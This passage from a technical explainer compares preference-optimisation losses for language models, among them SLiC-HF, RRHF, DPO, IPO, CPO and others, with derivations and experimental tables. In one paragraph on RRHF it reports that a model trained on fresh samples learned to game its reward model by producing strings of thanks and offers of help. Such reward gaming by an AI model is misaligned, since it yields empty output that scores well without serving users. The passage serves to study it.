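The first term is the hinge loss with margin δ, set to 1. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss (cross-entropy) on a target text y_ref, weighted by λ. Training starts from an SFT model, and the pairs can come from two sources.

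- In the direct version, they are the pairs that people labelled, even if other models wrote the responses.
- In the sample-and-rank version, the SFT model writes eight responses to each prompt. A separate ranking model, trained on the human labels, compares them in a knockout tournament. The seven matches give seven pairs.

The target y_ref is either the human-written text from the SFT data or the winner of the tournament. The choice made little difference to the results.

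With δ = 1, the hinge loss is 3 for pair A and 0 for pair B. Pair A gets a full-strength gradient until its gap reaches 1, while pair B gets none. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer a hinge loss for small models, since a logistic loss still produces gradients for pairs the model already gets right.

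Once the gap for a pair reaches δ, only the cross-entropy term continues to train the model on that prompt. If this term also raises the likelihood of y− and the gap falls below δ, the hinge term becomes active again. Together, the two terms fine-tune the model on y_ref under a soft constraint that the gap be at least δ, with the loss increasing by one unit for each nat the gap falls short.

### What takes the place of a reference model

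The hinge term uses no reference model, so anything that affects a response's raw likelihood, including its length, also affects the margin. The hinge form of DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood gap between the two responses before applying the hinge.

To keep the model near its starting point, SLiC-HF relies on the cross-entropy term instead of the KL penalty of RLHF. The 2022 SLiC experiments had compared the two:

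| Added term | Gain in ROUGE over fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 3.48% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.06% |
| KL divergence | 4.09% |

The KL term gave practically the same result as the cross-entropy term, but it needs a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. Zhao and colleagues measured KL divergence on the tokens of the human-written targets, whereas RLHF measures it on text that the model itself writes. Both added terms were therefore computed on the same text, which may be why they performed alike. The comparison doesn't show that cross-entropy can replace a KL penalty on the model's own output.

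Dropping the reference model saves memory. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, generates new responses throughout training and adjusts the model according to their rewards. The PPO set-up that Zhao and colleagues compared with theirs used four models of equal size during training: the model being trained, the reward model, the reference model, and a value model that predicts rewards from unfinished text. SLiC-HF keeps only the model being trained in memory, because all sampling and ranking happen beforehand.

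### Results on Reddit summaries

The main experiment used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries by their authors. It comes with 64,000 human comparisons of summaries by various models. Zhao and colleagues trained T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. They then used their 11-billion-parameter ranking model to compare each version's summaries with the human-written ones.

| Training | Words per summary | Win rate against human summaries |
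|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further SFT on the preferred summaries in the human labels | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The direct version used the same human labels as the further SFT on preferred summaries, but it also used the rejected summaries, and its win rate was 31 points higher. When the summaries came from the model itself, adding contrast raised the win rate by about 21 points. Sample-and-rank also benefited from scale, raising the win rate from 62.3% to 96.1% with an 11-billion-parameter model. Drawing 64 samples per post instead of eight made almost no difference.

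The ranking model that judged these outputs was also used to choose the training pairs for the sample-and-rank version and the checkpoint to keep for the direct version, so it is not an independent judge. But human raters confirmed the direction of the result. Shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the one from a sample-and-rank model 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those from SFT and further SFT 5% each.

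Raters also preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of an earlier PPO model with 6 billion parameters, by 66% to 34%. The result was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant, when SLiC-HF used a reward model that scores one summary at a time instead of the ranking model. SLiC-HF and the PPO model differed in much more than the loss, including the base model and the size of the model that supplied the preferences. SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two systems did about equally well among summaries of similar length. The experiment supports the claim that a much smaller model with a simpler method can match PPO, but it gives little support to the claim that the hinge loss is better.

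In the direct version, the loss fell as expected during training, but the summaries never stopped getting longer, so Zhao and colleagues had to select a checkpoint. They suspect this happened because the model was trained on other models' summaries, which it would not have written itself. The sample-and-rank version converged reliably, though its summaries still grew from 24 words to 38.

The raw gap may also contribute. A shorter preferred summary usually has the higher likelihood from the start, so the hinge is already satisfied, as in pair B. When the preferred summary is longer, the gap tends to be negative and the hinge applies its full gradient, as in pair A. Even if people had no preference about length, most of the active pairs would train the model to favour the longer text.

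### RRHF: no margin and average likelihoods

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, made the opposite choice on length. Their score p for a response is its average log-likelihood per token, and the loss is

Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)) − log π(best|x)

The sum runs over all pairs of responses to the prompt, and the last term is SFT on the response with the highest reward. The hinge has a margin of zero, so a pair adds nothing to the loss once the model scores the better response as high as the worse one. Yuan and colleagues found that training worked well without a margin and that tuning one took too much time.

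Averaging changes which pairs get trained. Pair A has averages of −1.1 for the preferred response and −2.0 for the rejected one, so its ranking loss is 0. Pair B has averages of −1.5 and −1.0, so its loss is 0.5. With SLiC-HF, only pair A needed training.

The experiments used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, and the prompts from HH-RLHF. Each prompt had six responses, four sampled from the model before training and two from the dataset. The same reward model ranked these responses and later scored the results. Perplexity here is GPT-2's perplexity on the model's responses, so low values mean predictable text.

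| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | −1.18 | 14.3 |
| PPO | −1.03 | 13.8 |
| RRHF | −1.03 | 14.8 |
| RRHF, responses from random sampling | −0.96 | 14.4 |
| RRHF, new responses during training | 0.34 | 63.8 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.8 |

RRHF matched PPO on reward, and human raters also judged the two about equal, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses for RRHF. Most of the improvement came from the ranking term. In one comparison, the reward was −1.03 with both terms and −1.14 with SFT on the best response alone.

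The last two rows show that a method can do without a reference model when the responses are fixed before training. The model can then only learn to prefer some of those responses over others, and fluency hardly changed. When the model generated new responses every 32 steps, the reward model overrated empty friendliness, and the model learned to produce strings of thanks and offers of help. Adding a KL penalty to the reward largely fixed this, but the penalty requires the reference model that RRHF was meant to avoid.

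Fixed responses are not a complete safeguard either. Starting from LLaMA, a base model with no instruction training, RRHF raised perplexity from 20.8 to 67.1 when trained on varied samples. It lowered perplexity to 17.0 when the samples came from ordinary beam search, which looks for high-probability text.

### Choosing the margin

Published margins differ enormously, partly because they apply to different quantities. In the table, *Click* is a method for avoiding toxic and repetitive text.

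| Method | Quantity compared | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-likelihood per token | 0 |
| SLiC-HF | Log-likelihood | 1 |
| SLIME | Log-likelihood | 1.5 |
| SLiC, final experiments | Log-likelihood | 10 |
| Click | Log-likelihood | 15 or 20 |
| BRIO | Log-likelihood divided by a power of length | 0.001 or 0.1 per rank |

When applied to the raw gap, a margin of 1 requires the better response to be 2.7 times as likely as the worse one, a margin of 10 requires 22,000 times, and a margin of 20 requires almost 500 million times. With a margin of 10, pair B would no longer meet the margin. Its loss would be 4, and the hinge would push on it as hard as on pair A.

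BRIO divides each summary's log-likelihood by a power of its length, so a small margin can require a large gap in log-likelihood. On one dataset the power is 2, and a margin of 0.001 between two 60-token summaries requires a gap of 3.6 nats. On another the power is 0.6, and a margin of 0.1 between two 25-token summaries requires a gap of only 0.7 nats, about a fifth as large.

A hinge's push on the gap also stops abruptly at the margin, and *SLIME* softens this with a second margin at 1. It multiplies the hinge, max(0, 1.5 − gap), by σ(−2.5(gap − 1)), which falls from nearly 1 for badly ordered pairs to 0.5 at a gap of 1. The push is about 1 for pair A, 0.8 at a gap of 1 and 0.2 just before it ends at a gap of 1.5. SimPO, another later method, puts a fixed target margin inside a logistic loss.

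The distance from the starting gap to the margin matters more than the size of the margin. A pair that starts at −2 has to move 22 nats to reach a margin of 20, and a pair that starts at −30 has to move 50. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Click* that a preferred response that is far less likely than the dispreferred one is often less fluent, so raising its likelihood damages the model's language. They therefore pair each bad response with the most likely good response that is still less likely than the bad one. They tested this on a chatbot with 365 million parameters, combining a hinge on the raw gap with the usual likelihood loss. The toxicity column gives the chance that at least one of 25 replies to a prompt is toxic, and the perplexities come from a larger chatbot.

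| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss on non-toxic text | 45.0% | 5.23 |
| Unlikelihood training | 45.3% | 6.32 |
| Cringe loss | 43.7% | 9.06 |
| Hinge, pairs of similar likelihood | 8.4% | 6.48 |
| Hinge, random pairs | 10.5% | 6.48 |
| Hinge, least likely good reply | 20.0% | 7.37 |

Pairing with the least likely good reply was worse on both measures. The effect on fluency was larger in the task of making GPT-2 write positive text, where perplexity was 57 with pairs of similar likelihood, 82 with random pairs and 109 with the least likely ones.

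In the table, the hinge also does much better than the two token-level penalties, at about the same perplexity as unlikelihood training. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the loss applying to the whole sequence, which leaves the model free to lower the probability of only the few tokens that make a reply toxic. But unlikelihood training had no effect here, whereas it made replies much safer in the Cringe loss experiments. The test here is much stricter because it counts the worst of 25 replies. The methods also trained on different bad text, since the hinge used the model's own replies.

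The evidence for requiring a wider gap when one response is much better than the other is weak, though the idea seems natural. In the SLiC comparison, the fixed margin beat margins scaled by quality and by rank, even though each loss had its own tuned β. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than how much they differ, but the differences in performance between the losses were under one percentage point.

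Rank-scaled margins still remained popular. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied BRIO's loss to emotional-support chats, ranking ten candidate replies by how widely acceptable people would find them. *CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar margin on HH-RLHF and skipped pairs whose rewards were nearly equal. Removing the margin lowered its reward score from 57.7 to 56.7 and slightly raised the overlap with reference answers. The dataset had only two responses per prompt, so the difference in rank was always one and the test could not show whether scaling the margin by rank helps. The result does favour having a margin over having none, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues found.

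Several methods set the margin separately for each pair, mostly in combination with DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a larger margin to pairs with a clear difference in reward and a smaller one to ambiguous pairs, whose labels are more likely to be wrong. An ordinary label doesn't record how strong a preference is, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a reward model's estimate of the difference in reward to weight each pair's loss, without changing the target. This requires training a separate reward model first.

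## DPO: measuring the likelihood gap against a reference model

The hinge loss in SLiC-HF sets the same target likelihood gap for every pair, although the raw gap depends heavily on the lengths of the two responses. DPO instead measures each pair's gap relative to its gap under the reference model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the loss from the RLHF objective to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, not to correct for length.

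### Deriving the loss from the RLHF objective

RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

(average reward r(x, y) of responses sampled from π) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

In the earlier example, the reference model assigns equal probability to the prompt's two possible answers. The first answer has a reward of 2.2, the second has a reward of 0, and β is 1.

| Probabilities of the two answers | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
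|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.98 | 0.37 | 1.61 |
| 100% and 0% | 2.20 | 0.69 | 1.51 |

The best possible split is 90/10. A model that always gave the better answer would earn more reward, but the KL penalty would more than cancel the gain.

The optimum has the same form for any reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The exponential raises the probability of responses with high rewards, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the example, the products are 0.5 × 9 and 0.5 × 1, so Z is 5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. π* is the best policy because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

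For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens, so nobody can compute it. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

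r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) = β(gap* − gap_ref)

Here gap* is the likelihood gap under π*, and gap_ref is the gap under the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge therefore prefers y+ with probability σ(β(gap* − gap_ref)). The last step puts the model in training in the place of the unknown π* and maximises the probability of the observed labels. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(β(gap − gap_ref))

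The trained model also serves as a reward model, with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any Bradley-Terry preferences, as long as β is positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model, and the implicit reward can express exactly one function from each such family. The prompt-dependent amount also cancels for rankings of more than two responses.

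Developers can compute gap_ref once for each pair before training. After that, only the model in training has to stay in memory.

### The reference gap as a margin that differs from pair to pair

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β σ(−β(gap − gap_ref)) × (∇log π(y+|x) − ∇log π(y−|x))

The bracket is the same for any loss on the gap. The reference model affects only the weight in front of it, which depends on how far the gap has moved since the start of training. The next table shows pairs A and B at β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, with a model that starts as a copy of the reference.

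| Change in gap | Gap of pair A | Gap of pair B | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +6 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| +2 | 0 | +8 | 0.598 | 0.045 |
| +10 | +8 | +16 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| +22 | +20 | +28 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| +50 | +48 | +56 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

The two pairs have the same loss and weight whenever their gaps have changed by the same amount. Pair B, which received no push under SLiC-HF, receives the same push as pair A under DPO. When pair A's gap reaches zero, the weight has dropped by only a tenth, so training continues to widen the gap. The weight halves only after the gap has changed by 11 nats, a factor of 60,000 in relative likelihood.

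β controls how soon the push fades. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a change of 10 nats reduces the weight to about 1% of its initial value, compared with 54% at β = 0.1. A large β therefore keeps the model close to the reference, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. But Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, points out that the dataset and β fix the distance in advance, whereas reinforcement learning applies the penalty to newly sampled responses and can adjust its strength along the way. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model on the way there.

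### The "unlikelihood" baseline and the need for the weight

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline that they called "unlikelihood" and attributed to Welleck and colleagues. It maximises

log π(y+|x) − α log π(y−|x), with α between 0 and 1

The baseline minimises log π(y−|x), which has no lower limit, so it differs from the loss that Welleck and colleagues proposed. With α = 1 it is the linear loss −gap, and with a smaller α it is a mixture of that loss and supervised fine-tuning on y+.

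The main test of how well DPO solves the RLHF problem used film reviews. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the continuations, which gave six pairs per opening. Because the classifier also supplied the true reward, the researchers could measure both each model's reward and its KL divergence from the reference.

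"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares 22 models trained with DPO, PPO, the "unlikelihood" baseline and fine-tuning on preferred responses, under varied settings that control how far a model moves from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. Since both methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO's weakness was its optimisation. The conditions suited DPO unusually well, because the reference model had written all the responses and a single score determined every label.

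Rafailov and colleagues found the unlikelihood baseline's output generally meaningless on summarisation and dialogue, and left the baseline out of both comparisons. One sampled summary of a Reddit post consisted of the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated over and over. They attribute the failure to unconstrained minimisation of the likelihood of y−.

At α = 1, the baseline's gradient differs from DPO's only in its weight. Once the likelihood gap has grown by 100 nats, DPO's weight at β = 0.1 is about 0.000005, while the baseline's is the same as at the start. The baseline's failure is therefore evidence that the weight has to shrink or drop to zero, but not that this requires a reference model, because a hinge loss on the raw gap also stops changing the model once the gap passes its margin.

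DPO did well on the Reddit summaries, although Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The same models then summarised news articles without further training, and DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 26% for PPO.

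### IPO and the wider family

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, as if every judge would agree, and the DPO loss on such a pair has no minimum. The squared loss of IPO gives the gap a finite target. In Lambert's notation, the loss is

(gap − gap_ref − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats above the reference gap, so the targets are +3 for pair A and +11 for pair B. Both pairs start with a loss of 25. When pair A's gap has risen from −2 to 0, its loss is 9 and the push has fallen by 40%, compared with 10% for DPO. If pair A's gap exceeds +3, the push reverses and narrows it.

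Tang and colleagues write IPO as (β(gap − gap_ref) − 1)², which sets the target 1/β above the reference gap, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. The two versions are equivalent if β is twice as large in theirs, but copying the same β from one to the other doubles or halves the target.

Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) is a family of losses that apply a function ℓ to z = β(gap − gap_ref). DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with a reference model belong to this family and differ only in ℓ. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO uses the squared loss with a margin of 1, and the hinge loss also has a margin of 1. Other classification losses, such as the exponential loss e^(−z), would also work.

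Tang and colleagues also show that the derivation of DPO does not depend on the logistic function. For any ℓ in the family, the model that minimises the loss is the RLHF optimum for the reward function that minimises the same ℓ on the preference data. Choosing ℓ therefore means choosing a reward function. With the squared loss, and without assuming Bradley-Terry preferences, the reward of a response is, up to a constant, its probability of beating another response drawn from the data.

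The choice matters most when judges nearly agree. Suppose many judges label the same pair and some prefer y−. The next table gives the change in gap that minimizes the average loss on that pair, with β = 0.1 and Lambert's version of IPO.

| Judges who prefer y+ | DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 | 10 or more |

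DPO's target gap rises steeply as agreement approaches 100%, while IPO's levels off. The hinge loss's target depends only on which response the majority prefers. In practice, a model cannot fit each pair separately, so conflicting labels on similar pairs keep its gaps smaller even when each pair has only one label.

The choice of loss function may matter less than the choice of β. In a controlled experiment and a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that losses in this family traded off performance against distance from the reference model in similar ways. The best β differed considerably between them, because the hinge and squared losses restrain the model more strongly than the logistic loss at the same β.

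### Cho's hinge version of DPO

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, argues that the reference model directs the training to the wrong pairs. He gives the reference gap a coefficient of its own, γ, and replaces the logistic loss with a hinge:

max(0, γ gap_ref − β gap)

Two reference models can rank responses identically but differ in the size of the likelihood gaps between them, and the separate coefficient γ allows for this difference. In standard DPO, γ equals β, so a more confident reference model automatically results in larger margins.

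With γ = β, the loss is zero once the gap is at least as large as the reference gap. If the reference model favours the worse response, the new model can favour it too and still have zero loss. A gap of −2 is enough for pair A, while pair B, which the reference model ranks correctly, needs a gap of at least +6. In Cho's reading, DPO requires the smallest gaps on the pairs where the reference model is wrong.

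A model that starts as a copy of the reference meets this condition on every pair, so the hinge version has zero loss and the model learns nothing. The original DPO loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, with the gradient weight at half its maximum, so Cho is wrong to expect it to start very close to zero with very little learning. The hinge in GPO also starts with a full-strength gradient, because it requires the gap to exceed the reference gap by 1/β. Cho's hinge version produces no learning because it leaves out this margin.

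The asymmetry he describes does appear in the logistic loss when γ is larger than β. The next table gives the initial gradient weights with β = 0.1.

| γ | Pair A (reference wrong) | Pair B (reference right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reference) | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 (standard DPO) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.100 |

Without a reference, the loss weights the pair with the wrong order more heavily. With γ = 1, it weights the pair with the right order seven times as heavily as the other. Standard DPO is between these cases and weights both pairs equally at the start of training.

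Cho's concern is stronger later in training and for pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong. If a pair has a gap of −30 under the reference model and training raises it by 10 nats, the gap is still −20, but the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.050 to 0.027. When the gap reaches zero, the weight is 0.005, whereas a loss without a reference would give the pair a weight of 0.05 at the same point.

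Cho suspects that DPO succeeds because of luck, tuning and early stopping rather than its theoretical motivation. He gives no experiments to support this, and his argument about zero loss cannot support it either. He also notes that SimPO, which appeared while he was writing, amounts to setting γ to zero and adding a constant margin.

### When the reference model favours the worse response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument, with proofs and experiments, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They show that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, gap_ref − gap), which is Cho's hinge with γ = β. In this sense DPO is a soft margin loss with gap_ref as its target. When the reference model gives y− the higher likelihood, this target is negative, and the loss can fall while the model continues to favour y−.

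This limit is a poor guide to training at ordinary values of β. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss divided by β is 6.9 at the start of training, where the hinge is zero. Pair A has a target of −2 in the limit, but DPO's weight on the pair has hardly fallen when the pair's gap reaches 0. The weight falls much further for a pair with a reference gap of −47, to about 2% of its initial value by the time the pair's gap reaches 0.

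Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum favours y+ in every pair. By the formula for the optimum,

gap* = gap_ref + (r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))/β

For pair A at β = 0.1, gap* is positive if the difference in rewards is more than 0.2, meaning that judges prefer y+ more than 55% of the time. With a reference gap of −30, they would have to prefer it more than 95% of the time. Below these levels, the KL penalty outweighs the reward, and the RLHF optimum gives the worse response the higher likelihood.

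The proof that the two methods then diverge relies on the DPO loss falling as the gap widens beyond gap*. But this happens for any pair with a single label, including pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. If the labels vary between judges as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the average DPO loss is lowest at gap*, whether gap* is positive or negative. A reference model that favours bad responses is therefore a problem for both RLHF and DPO, but does not by itself make their objectives diverge.

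The problem could still be common. Yang and colleagues estimated that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with β = 0.1, fails their condition on 45.5% of the pairs in a widely used type of preference dataset. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the reward term added only 0.2 nats on average. An average of 0.2 corresponds to judges who prefer y+ 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. The estimate is in effect the share of pairs with a negative raw gap, and many of these gaps may be negative simply because the preferred response is longer, as in pair A.

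#### The proposed correction

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a positive gap. They abbreviate it as CPO, an abbreviation that more often stands for contrastive preference optimisation, a different method. The loss is

−log σ(β(gap − gap_ref) − m), with m = γ(1/π_ref(y+|x) + 1/π_ref(y−|x))

The extra margin m is larger for responses that the reference model considers unlikely. γ is a new coefficient, unrelated to Cho's, and worked best at 0.25. As written, the formula gives pair A a margin of about a billion, because its responses have probabilities below one in a hundred million. The loss would then be effectively linear, so its gradient would not shrink during training. Average probabilities per token would give a margin of 2.6, so the experiments presumably used some rescaled version.

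Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on two benchmarks in which language models judge responses to user instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.6% with the correction and 25.1% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, which is more difficult, the win rate was 32.6% with the correction and 28.9% with DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap.

They then damaged the reference model on purpose by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the data. Both methods started from the damaged model and trained on the rest of the data with the correct labels.

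| Data used for the damage | Pairs with a negative reference gap | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

The correction has a large advantage here, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference model. Training also started from the damaged model, so DPO had to undo the damage while using a bad reference. The extra margin makes the training signal stronger and longer-lasting, which would help undo the damage regardless of the reference gap. A smaller β or longer training might have helped DPO in the same way.

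Yang and colleagues also tested the theory more directly by replacing every negative reference gap with zero and leaving the rest of DPO unchanged. This should help if negative targets are the main problem. On the undamaged model, this version scored 23.9%, while the full correction scored 34.0% with the same judge. The full correction's benefit must therefore come largely from something other than removing negative targets. The result also casts doubt on a second method in the paper, not yet tested there, which replaces any reference gap below a chosen threshold with approximately the threshold. The version with zero is a special case of that method.

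### Choosing the reference model

The derivation of DPO requires a reference model that gives some probability to every response. Softmax guarantees this, but Raheja and Pochhi describe the implicit reward as poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model would almost never generate. The reward depends on a small difference between two large negative log-likelihoods. If a response has a log-likelihood of −200 nats, a 5% change in that number shifts the implicit reward by 1 at β = 0.1, which is enough to move a preference probability from 50% to 73%.

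Ideally, the reference model is the one that generated the responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the SFT model and using that model as the reference. When the pairs came from an unknown model, as in HH-RLHF, they fine-tuned a base model on the preferred responses to get a reference closer to the data. DPO still worked on the Reddit pairs, which came from a different SFT model with similar training, so the match does not have to be exact.

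Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that methods that train on fixed pairs, such as DPO and IPO, need data that covers whatever any candidate model might generate. Reinforcement learning only needs data that covers what the best model would generate, because it samples new responses during training.

Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's Bradley-Terry assumption also fails when different groups of judges have different preferences. Identifying these groups requires rankings of at least three responses, since pairwise labels are not enough.

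#### Updating the reference during training

Some methods replace the reference model as training proceeds. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues connect this with over-optimisation, in which a model's responses get worse as it moves away from its reference. In one comparison they cite, from work on a variant called M-DPO, an updated reference gave better results than a fixed one.

If the current model becomes the new reference after pair A's gap has risen by 10 nats, gap_ref rises from −2 to +8. The gradient weight on the pair goes back up from 0.027 to 0.050, and the loss returns to 0.693. Updating the reference restores every pair's gradient weight to its starting value in the same way. It also removes the tie to the original model, so the model can move further from the original with each round, even if each step is small.

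#### A reference that has already seen the data

*Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a better-trained reference in another way. It first trains the SFT model on the preference data as usual. It then starts again from the SFT model and trains on the same data, using the model from the first run as the reference. This gives the model a reference to move towards, instead of one that holds it back near its starting point.

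Because the model and its reference differ at the start, the pairs no longer start with equal weights. Suppose the first round raised the gap of one pair by 10 nats, left another unchanged, and lowered the gap of a third by 10 nats because its label conflicted with most of the data. At β = 0.1, the second round starts with weights of 0.073, 0.050 and 0.027 for these pairs. It gives more weight to pairs that the first round could learn and less to likely labelling errors. It could equally give less weight to correct labels on unusual prompts, since the first round would have trouble learning those too.

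#### Several references at once

A further option is to combine reference models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a version of DPO that computes the loss separately against each reference and takes a weighted average, with weights that sum to one:

−Σ α_k log σ(β(gap − gap_ref,k))

Each reference model sets its own margin for each pair. If a second reference model has a gap of +4 on pair A, the two margins are −2 and +4. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the initial gradient weight is 0.057 instead of 0.050. The second reference contributes more of this weight because the model is further below its margin. The effect on a single pair is modest unless the references disagree by tens of nats, and the developer must also choose the weights α_k.

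## Losses that need no reference model: CPO, ORPO and SimPO

The reference model contributes one number per pair to the DPO loss, the gap between the likelihoods it assigns to the two responses. Three methods from 2024 leave this number out. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) adds an SFT loss on the preferred response instead. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) compares average likelihoods per token and adds a fixed margin.

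### CPO and the uniform reference

A reference model that gave every response the same probability would have a gap of zero on every pair, and the DPO loss would reduce to −log σ(β gap). Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use this as their preference term and add SFT loss on y+:

−log σ(β gap) − log π(y+|x)

At β = 0.1, the preference term is 0.798 for pair A and 0.437 for pair B. The gradient weights are 0.055 and 0.035, as in DPO without a reference gap.

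"Uniform" has to mean uniform over whole responses. A model that picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give each token a log-probability of −10.8 nats. Its gap would be −108 nats on pair A and +130 nats on pair B, only because the two responses in each pair differ in length.

A uniform reference also changes the RLHF objective behind DPO. The KL penalty becomes a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and the optimum becomes

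π*(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)/β)

The pre-trained model no longer appears in this formula, so a fluent answer and a garbled one with the same reward would be equally likely. In CPO, fluency therefore has to come from the weights at the start of training and the SFT term.

#### The upper-bound argument

Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with an upper bound. They imagine an ideal reference π_w that matches the distribution of preferred responses exactly, and show that for some constant C

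(DPO loss with reference π_w) + C ≤ −log σ(β gap)

The proof assumes that π_w(y+|x) = 1. Write a for π(y+|x)^β, b for π(y−|x)^β and q for π_w(y−|x)^β.

1. The DPO loss is then −log[aq/(aq + b)].
2. Adding the constant C = log q gives log(aq + b) − log a.
3. Because q is at most 1, this is no larger than log(a + b) − log a, which equals −log σ(β gap).

The assumption is too strong. If π_w gives y+ a probability of 1, it must give y− a probability of 0. Then q is 0, C is minus infinity, and the DPO loss is infinite.

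A weaker assumption is enough to prove the inequality. Let gap_w be the ideal model's gap, and set C = −β gap_w. The left side becomes log(e^(−β gap_w) + e^(−β gap)), which is at most log(1 + e^(−β gap)) as long as gap_w is not negative. So the ideal model only has to rank the pair correctly. But the bound then applies to any reference that does so, including the ordinary SFT model on pair B.

The bound also does not show that the two losses lead to the same model. If 73% of judges prefer y+ and β is 0.1, CPO's preference term is lowest at a gap of 10 nats, while the DPO loss with the ideal reference is lowest at a gap of gap_w + 10 nats.

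The SFT term comes from a constraint that keeps the model close to π_w on the preferred data. With π_w(y+|x) = 1 again, the KL divergence in the constraint reduces to −log π(y+|x). The constraint therefore keeps the model close to the preferred responses, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF keeps it close to the model it started from.

As written, the SFT term is also far stronger than the preference term. On pair A, the whole loss raises log π(y+|x) with force 1.055 and lowers log π(y−|x) with force 0.055. Fine-tuning software often averages the SFT loss over tokens, which would reduce the first force to 0.105 and leave the second unchanged.

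#### The test on translation

Xu and colleagues developed CPO for ALMA-13B, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. Each of about 20,000 training sentences had three translations, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. Two rating models scored all three without using a reference translation, and the best became y+ and the worst y−. For translations into English, one rating model scored ALMA's version above the human one in 73% of cases and the other did so in 60%, so imitating the human text would often have made the model worse.

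The table gives average scores from one of the two raters, KIWI-XXL.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 82.66 | 81.50 |
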